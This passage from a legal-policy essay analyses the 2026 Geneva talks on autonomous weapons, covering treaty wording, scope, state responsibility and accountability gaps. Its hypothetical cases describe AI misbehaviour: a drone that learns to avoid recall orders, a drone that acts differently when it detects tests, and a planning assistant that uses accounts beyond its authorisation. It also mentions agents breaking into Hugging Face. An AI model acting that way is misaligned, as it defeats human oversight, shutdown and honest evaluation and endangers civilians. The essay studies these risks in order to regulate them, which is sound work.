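In the September text, "is prohibited" and "must not" mark conduct that the law of war already forbids, whatever the status of the text. "Must" marks a positive duty that already exists, though Türkiye accepted it only for duties that each state already has. "Shall" means much the same in ordinary English, but treaty drafters use it to create obligations, so some delegations rejected it. "Should" makes a recommendation. Replacing "must" with "should" can do harm, because a state may later cite the wording as evidence that a duty it dislikes was only ever advice.

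In August the chair avoided all these verbs in the paragraphs on human control. The chair wrote that control "is needed", that exercising it "entails" considering certain factors, and that the measures "include, inter alia" those on the list. This helped states with incompatible views to accept the same sentences. Bangladesh complained that such wording risked turning essential safeguards into options, and Egypt objected that it did not specify who had to carry them out. Ireland said that if the measures became merely illustrative, the text would lose its main value and only restate the law.

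The ICRC considered all the measures necessary for every autonomous weapon, with the details varying from case to case. Canada, Czechia and South Korea saw them as examples that states could choose from, depending on the circumstances. Switzerland's position was in between. It accepted that control can be indirect and can come before the attack, but insisted that a prior assessment is not enough and that states must put the necessary measures in place.

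The ICRC's argument is persuasive for the limits on targets, time and area, because these have no fixed thresholds and almost any responsible commander already meets them. The argument is harder to apply to deactivation.

Paragraph 36 of the adopted elements, which contains the measures of human control, probably does not use the word "must". On 4 September Türkiye listed paragraphs that did, including the rule on anticipating effects and the paragraph on legal reviews. It did not list paragraph 36, but it said the list was incomplete. If paragraph 36 does lack the word, the provisions most useful against a weapon that escapes control are among those that states were least willing to describe as law.

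### The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer

A dispute over verbs also led to the removal of the only prohibition that applied before a weapon was used, which barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Under the December text, states could keep or obtain the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions contains a similar exception.

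On 2 September, Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to match the obligations "never under any circumstances" to have a weapon, which appear in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, or to create a different standard. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia accepted the paragraph on the understanding that later negotiators would work out how it operated and what exceptions applied. The next day the chair deleted it and said it might become part of future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons reach the wrong hands.

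A ban on transfers would have had precedents in the CCW. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to transfer those weapons to anyone, and the amended mines protocol has a similar rule for prohibited mines. None of the five protocols bans manufacture, so a ban on that would have been new.

The deletion matters because the remaining prohibitions concern use, and the person who uses a weapon is often the last to learn about a fault from training. Suppose the patrol drone's makers sell 200 to an allied army. The army receives the trained software but not the reward or the simulated landscapes used to train it. A year later, the makers' engineers discover that the drones avoid being recalled. The army's commanders may still rely on the manual in good faith, and no known provision of the adopted text requires the seller to stop deliveries or warn them.

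The deleted paragraph would not have stopped the seller from continuing to deliver this drone. It covered only weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the law of war, and an army could still use the drone lawfully over deserted hills. The paragraph would have established that those who make and sell an autonomous weapon have duties of their own, but its threshold was too high to cover most misbehaviour by such weapons, which makes them unlawful to use in some places but not in others.

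The loss of another December provision was probably more serious for faults that arise in training. Under that provision, the rules in this part of the text "must be taken into account" in a weapon's design and development as well as its use. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text no longer refers to design and development. The provision would have required the patrol drone's developers to consider deactivation when they chose its reward. For example, they could have given a recalled drone the reward it would have expected from the rest of the mission, so that it gained nothing by avoiding the order. Their estimate of that reward would never be perfect, but it would remove most of the incentive. Legal reviews and tests may still reveal such a fault, but only after the developers have trained it into the drone.

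## Whether the law of war reduces misbehaviour to human error or weapon failure

Without its references to design and development, the adopted text is mostly about autonomous weapons in use and the people who use them. A sceptic could conclude that it has no room for a learned system that competently does something nobody wanted. The argument has four steps:

1. The text covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets.
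2. Its duties concern attacks in armed conflict.
3. Those duties bind states and people, never machines.
4. Any harm must therefore come from someone's wrongful decision or from an accident with a weapon.

Armed forces tend to attribute their mistakes to human error or equipment failure. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US military investigators blamed human errors, made worse by failures of process and equipment. They did not call the attack a war crime because they found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people. If a drone that had learned to avoid recall orders killed refugees, an inquiry using the same categories would probably classify the drone's behaviour as equipment failure, although the equipment had worked.

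A state can break the law because of what its forces as a whole failed to find out, even if no individual made a culpable mistake and no part of the weapon broke. The argument is largely right about which systems the text covers and completely right that machines have no duties, but its conclusion does not follow.

### Which systems paragraph 25 covers

Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons that the rest of the text covers. According to the United Nations transcript, the draft that South Africa read out on 31 August describes one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated" technological components, which together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. States argued over this paragraph until the last evening. UNODA lists a paper of suggestions from the chair on this paragraph alone.

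By 4 September, "can" had apparently become "is capable of". The chair said for the record that these words apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the characterisation does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to make it do so but had not adopted them.

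The chair's reading helps with misbehaviour because it classifies a drone by what it is able to do. If purpose were the test, a manufacturer whose drone was meant to fire only with an operator's approval could argue that it was not an autonomous weapon even when it fired without approval. The method of programming makes no difference either. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explained that the Pentagon's definitions depend on people being able to rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. The patrol drone is therefore an autonomous weapon in all five of the cases that involve it.

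The chair made his statement in a formal meeting shortly before adoption and nobody contradicted it, though it is not part of the text. Türkiye, the only delegation to speak afterwards, said it would not discuss paragraph 25, but called the characterisation "descriptive" and open to later change.

The verb "identify" caused trouble for a different reason. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that some delegations took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others took it to mean drawing up the profile. The ICRC warned that the second meaning would exclude the many autonomous weapons that cannot set their own profiles. The patrol drone would be excluded because its makers programmed it to look for radar vehicles. Yet it might be covered again if it had learned to strike long vehicles on high ground, since it would then have formed its own profile. The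 chair's statement suggests the first meaning, because he spoke of a system determining which objects within a given class to identify, select and engage.

South Africa wanted to write "positively identify", which it thought would add certainty and help with accountability. The phrase is sensible as a safety standard, but in a characterisation it could have had the opposite effect. The owner of a drone that mistakes tankers for radar vehicles might have claimed that the rules on autonomous weapons did not cover the drone, because it does not positively identify its targets.

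The paragraph also appears to leave out weapons that engage only a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. The chair explained that those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine this group, which could be one particular formation. US policy has a similar category, semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and they include some "fire and forget" missiles.

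Suppose staff photograph four radar vehicles and send the drone after those four. If it can attack nothing else, it falls outside the characterisation, but if its training also enables it to attack any long vehicle nearby, the chair's reading suggests that the rules apply. A state could reply that its personnel chose the targets and that it never meant the drone to attack anything else. This reply is weak because it relies on a test of purpose that the group declined to adopt.

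### Planning assistants, decision support and general-purpose agents

The planning assistant is not itself an autonomous weapon, but it can be a component of one, depending on what it is connected to.

If the assistant sends coordinates straight to drones that fire without anyone's approval, the assistant and the drones are together a combination that identifies, selects and engages targets. If an officer has to approve each strike, a human intervenes and the combination falls outside the characterisation, even if the officer gives the decision little thought. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The army replied that the program was a database for cross-checking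 sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Even if the officers' account is accurate, paragraph 25 would probably not cover such a system, because a person approved every attack.

A third arrangement is harder. The planning assistant has already used an account that it was not supposed to use. If it can also access the account of an officer who approves strikes, it can approve one itself. Nobody designed it to do that, but on the chair's reading the design does not matter, so the army would be operating an autonomous weapon without knowing it. A legal reviewer would therefore need to ask which accounts the software can access, as well as which it is meant to use.

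The words "functionally integrated" are the most likely obstacle to that reading. The chair said on 31 August that some delegations wanted to delete, move or rephrase them. The phrase fits an assistant that an army has connected to its drones, but it fits much less well if software breaks into a weapons network from outside, as the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because nobody has integrated it with the weapons. The text does not cover agents like those as long as they have no weapon to control. If an army gave such an agent authority over a missile launcher, the characterisation would apply from that moment, even though the agent's makers had built it to write software.

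A limit like this was to be expected because the CCW deals with weapons. The UN can address the rest in the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/239 on artificial intelligence in the military domain in December 2024. That resolution also covers systems that are not weapons.

### Attacks, exercises and incidents without a shot

Most duties in the text concern attacks. The First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. A drone that leaves its area, ignores three recalls and lands without firing has not carried out an attack under this definition.

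The law of war as a whole covers more than this. States must review new weapons and instruct their forces in peacetime. During a conflict, Article 57 of the protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which include troop movements as well as attacks. An army that knowingly let software send armed drones over a town at random could breach that duty before any of them fired.

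The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS reflected this wider scope. It affirmed that the law of war "applies fully to the development and use" of autonomous weapons and recommended measures "prior to potential deployment". Türkiye took a narrower view on 2 September, saying that the law of war governs the use of weapons in armed conflict and does not generally ban their manufacture or transfer without a specific treaty. The adopted elements are closer to Türkiye's position. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair's outline for the preparatory committee describes human control as a way to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

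The United States had complained that some paragraphs "exceed the scope of the CCW", according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. It gave the two paragraphs on bias as examples, because they had no link to the use of weapons or to the law of war. That is a fair criticism of the drafting. But in its replacement text, the United States asked states to reduce unintended bias in data sets, AI models and other components when that bias may increase the risk that a weapon will engage civilians. People choose data sets and train models long before an attack, so the United States accepted that a recommendation can cover development if its purpose is to protect civilians in later attacks. A recommendation to reward a drone properly for obeying recalls would meet the same condition.

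In peacetime, however, human error and weapon failure might not explain every accident. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile that came down in Pakistan and killed nobody. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August an inquiry found that three officers had departed from procedure, and the government dismissed them. Both explanations were available because people had designed the missile to do one thing. If a patrol drone on a border exercise struck a neighbour's radar because of something it had learned in training, investigators might need a third explanation.

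The Geneva elements would add little to that inquiry. Other rules would apply, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and the duty to respect a neighbour's territory. These apply even without an armed conflict, and they concern what the state did, whatever kind of software it used.

### State responsibility without a guilty individual

Everyone at the Geneva talks seems to agree that machines have no legal duties. The United Kingdom said that the human, not the system, exercises "legal agency". The United States objected to the phrase "the object of an attack by" autonomous weapons, because weapons are not persons, and suggested "by means of" instead.

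This does not shield a state from responsibility. If a weapon is a means of attack, what it does is part of the attack that people launched with it. Türkiye, which wanted weaker verbs in most of these paragraphs, called it well settled that a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A state's armed forces are one of its organs and they launched the drone, so the state cannot escape responsibility by saying that the drone acted alone.

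The state must also have broken a rule. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the general law in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles add no general requirement that anyone intended harm or was negligent, so whether intent or negligence matters depends on the rule in question.

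The standard for precautions is what was feasible. In the recall case, the commander had no reason to doubt the manual, but the engineers could have found the fault during training. If those engineers worked for the defence ministry, the state as a whole could have known. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships and killed sailors. The court could not establish who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible without having to find a guilty individual, because nobody could have laid them there without Albania's knowledge and Albania had given no warning.

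Applying this to the drone raises two difficulties. First, Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a ministry's lawyers would say that software engineers do neither. A good reply is that planners can take precautions only with the information they receive, so a state that has no way of passing on known faults has not done everything feasible. No court is known to have applied this argument to a weapon that uses machine learning. Second, a private company may have trained the drone. A company is not normally a state organ, so the question would then be whether the state's own testers and reviewers should have found the fault.

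A state can breach its duty of precaution because the knowledge it needed was scattered among people who each did their own job adequately. Wrongful decisions and accidents are therefore not the only possibilities, and this third one fits the recall case better than operator error or malfunction does.

The case of the drone that changes its behaviour when it detects a test is different, because its engineers did check. If nobody could feasibly have discovered the problem, the first fatal strike probably breaches no rule, and the state owes the victims no reparation, though it may still choose to pay them. In 1996, without accepting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of Iranians killed when its warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988.

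Some treaties close this gap by making a state liable even when it has breached no obligation. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada relied partly on that convention, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should similarly be liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no person acted wilfully. Governments would be slow to agree, since the law of war already allows them to cause some civilian harm without paying for it.

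### Intent and honest mistakes

Criminal law is much closer to what the sceptic describes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an attack on civilians is a war crime only if the perpetrator intentionally directs it at them, and a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that it will cause clearly excessive harm. The statute's general rule on consequences requires that a person mean to cause them or know that they will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's appeals judges have interpreted "will occur in the ordinary course of events" as virtual certainty. If a commander sincerely believes that her drone will return when she recalls it, she has neither the intent nor the knowledge.

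Her mistake would not have to be reasonable, because the statute excuses any mistake of fact that removes the required mental element, and an unreasonable belief can do that. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake must also be reasonable to relieve the state of responsibility. This matters for weapons that use machine learning, because if honesty were enough, a ministry would have a reason not to ask its engineers about possible problems.

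Some courts have applied a lower threshold. The First Additional Protocol reserves the term "grave breach" for certain acts committed "wilfully", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessly. An officer who sent a drone out again over a crowded road, knowing that it had ignored recalls near civilians, might meet that standard. A developer who chose a poor reward years earlier and never thought about recalls probably would not, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

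Command responsibility does not fill the gap. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes she should have known her subordinates were committing, but a drone cannot commit a crime.

Türkiye had these problems in mind when it objected to paragraph 44, under which states "must ensure" individual accountability. It argued that "ensure" suggests a guaranteed result and offered "must uphold" as a compromise. Türkiye was right in the case of the drone that recognises tests, because a state cannot guarantee that some individual is criminally responsible for a fault that nobody could have found.

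National military law covers more, since it can punish negligence and breaches of procedure, as India did after its accidental launch. But it too requires that someone departed from a procedure. If an army has no rule requiring engineers to check what a drone has learned about recalls, an engineer who does not check has not breached any procedure.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Well before the Geneva talks began, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. In his view, manufacturers and operators of machines that keep learning lose some of that control in principle, so society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

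Robert Sparrow applied a version of this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he considered three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime.

- The programmer may have warned users that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are hers.
- The commander did order its use, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame her for choices that she could not control.
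- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Because Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard rejected the starting point. He thought it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. In his view, either the weapon is a real agent and can bear responsibility, or its behaviour expresses decisions that people made collectively when they built it. The second description suits hand-written software, but it fits less well with the drone that avoids being recalled. People decided how to reward that drone and what to test, but nobody decided that it should avoid recall.

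Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a more practical answer in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which public authorities decide how much risk of failure to tolerate. If a bridge falls short of that standard, its engineers are to blame. If it meets the standard and still collapses in an exceptional storm, there may be nobody to blame, but people do not usually conclude that building bridges is wrong. Simpson and Müller therefore judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians.

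Their comparison answers Sparrow well for the tanker and recall cases, where proper testing could have revealed the fault and somebody can be responsible for omitting it. It is less convincing for the drone that recognises tests. A tolerance is meaningful only if people can measure whether the weapon is within it, and this drone's test results would show a failure rate far below the real one. For that drone, Matthias seems right that nobody is to blame for the first failure. But the state may still have duties, since it can compensate the victims, ground the drones and warn its allies without finding anyone to blame. Sparrow's stronger conclusion also depends on a theory of just war that many of his critics do not share.

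### What "unintended engagement" means

The draft text's paragraph on promoting accountability also aimed to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", its term for harm that nobody wanted. The term comes from American policy. The US Department of Defense, now the Department of War, uses it in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Sari (2026), a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the version of 25 January 2023, but the department may have replaced it since.

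The directive defines an unintended engagement, roughly, as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition applies whatever the cause. It would cover the strike on the weather service's vehicle, the missile that hit the farm and the attack on the tanker. It would also cover the strike among the refugees, because of the unacceptable harm to people nearby. It would not cover the planning assistant's changes, because the assistant used no force and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

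The directive also requires designers to reduce the probability of failures that could lead to such engagements. It defines failure broadly enough to include a system not performing as intended, and lists causes ranging from human error and malfunction to enemy interference and unexpected battlefield situations. The list does not name misbehaviour, but it is open-ended.

The Geneva draft borrowed the term but left out the duty on designers. Under the December version, states should reduce the risk of unintended engagements by providing understandable interfaces, guidance for personnel, and training in that guidance and in the weapon's limitations. All of these help an operator avoid mistakes. In the recall case, the operator understood her screen, followed her instructions and sent the order promptly. So although the term covers misbehaviour, the draft's remedies are designed for operator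 error. This supports the sceptic better than anything in the wording on scope. The American amendment to the paragraph would have added automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, which is also a problem of users.

### Safety rules that do not name the hazard

The best reply to the sceptic comes from safety law, which regularly protects people against things that have no duties and are not broken. For example, the keeper of a dangerous animal has a duty to maintain its cage, and in many countries is liable if it bites someone. Courts do not have to classify the bite as the keeper's error or a defect in the animal.

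A precaution also doesn't have to name the cause of the danger. Rules on steam boilers require a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, whether because a gauge has stuck, an operator has fallen asleep or the designer has miscalculated. A timer that cuts power to the patrol drone's weapon would likewise protect civilians whatever caused the drone to misbehave, and a rule requiring such timers would bind only states and manufacturers.

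The European Union has written rules like this for machines that learn. Its 2023 Machinery Regulation covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Manufacturers must build these systems so that they do not cause a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, they record data on safety-related decisions, and people can correct the machine at all times. The regulation does not cover weapons, but it shows that lawmakers can regulate what learned software does without deciding whether the software malfunctioned and without giving it any duties.

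This reply refutes the inference from "only people have duties" to "every harm is error or accident", but it is weaker as a defence of the current Geneva text. General duties of precaution protect against hazards people think of, and the debates of September 2026 suggest that few delegations were thinking of this one. Boiler inspectors check for excess pressure because engineers learned from many explosions that it was dangerous. Armies have no comparable record of weapons with learned behaviour evading orders. An army told to take feasible precautions will probably check the radio and the operator's training, but may not examine the reward used to train the weapon. Naming a hazard makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have been expected to check for it, even though naming it does not create the duty to guard against it.

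### Wording for the remaining cases

Some of the missing wording already exists in a political declaration on responsible military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It says states should have safeguards against failures in military AI, including the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes closer to misbehaviour than anything in the known Geneva drafts, and it would include the planning assistant because the declaration covers military AI in general. However, the declaration is not binding, and a drone that hides its behaviour from tests would not demonstrate it until it was too late.

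The table lists existing proposals alongside invented examples of wording for what they leave out. No state is known to have proposed the invented wording.

| Case | Possible wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that avoids recalls | People keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system" | Proposed by Ireland, 2026 |
| Drone that avoids recalls | Safeguards cover behaviour acquired in training that users did not intend, whether or not a component has failed | Illustration |
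| Drone that recognises tests | Ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Proposed by the ICRC, 2021 |
| Drone that recognises tests | Testing includes checks for behaviour that changes when the system can detect a test | Illustration |
| Missed recall that harms nobody | States investigate any action outside a weapon's authorisation, even without a possible violation | Illustration |
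| Planning assistant | Ability to deactivate military AI that demonstrates unintended behaviour | US-led declaration, 2023 |
| Planning assistant | The measures also apply to software able to direct an autonomous weapon or alter its mission | Illustration |

The 2019 passage on loss of control that Russia wanted to restore might also partly serve this purpose, and every party has accepted it before. But without a definition of loss of control, a state could satisfy the passage by protecting its drones against hijacking.

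Of the illustrations, the sentence about behaviour acquired in training would probably achieve the most with the least change to the text, because it could be added to a paragraph on testing or deactivation without changing who has the duty. It would also remove the easiest excuse, that a weapon with no broken parts has not failed. The sentence about software detecting tests is more demanding, because engineers do not yet have a dependable way to show that software behaves the same when it is not being tested. A state could comply only by looking for differences and reporting honestly how thoroughly it had searched.

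The mandate for 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument by consensus, does not rule out any of the wording that concerns weapons. Paragraph 25 allows for later changes to the characterisation. Anews reported that Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to aim for "the strongest possible" instrument. Yeni Şafak reported that the conference's president described a narrower task, deciding which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. Even then, the regulations could include a duty to guard against unintended behaviour.

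The need for consensus is the larger obstacle. Russia sees no need for new restrictions, and the United States wants every measure tied to the rules on attacks. The sentence about behaviour acquired in training has the best chance of meeting the American condition. The rule on precautions requires a commander to suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that it would cause excessive civilian harm, and a drone that ignores recalls makes that harder. The United States would also find it awkward to call "unintended behavior" an unclear concept after using the phrase in its own declaration. A paragraph covering the planning assistant is much less likely to be accepted, because the group's subject is still autonomous weapons. A delegation that thought the paragraphs on bias exceeded the CCW's scope would be very unlikely to accept one on scheduling software.
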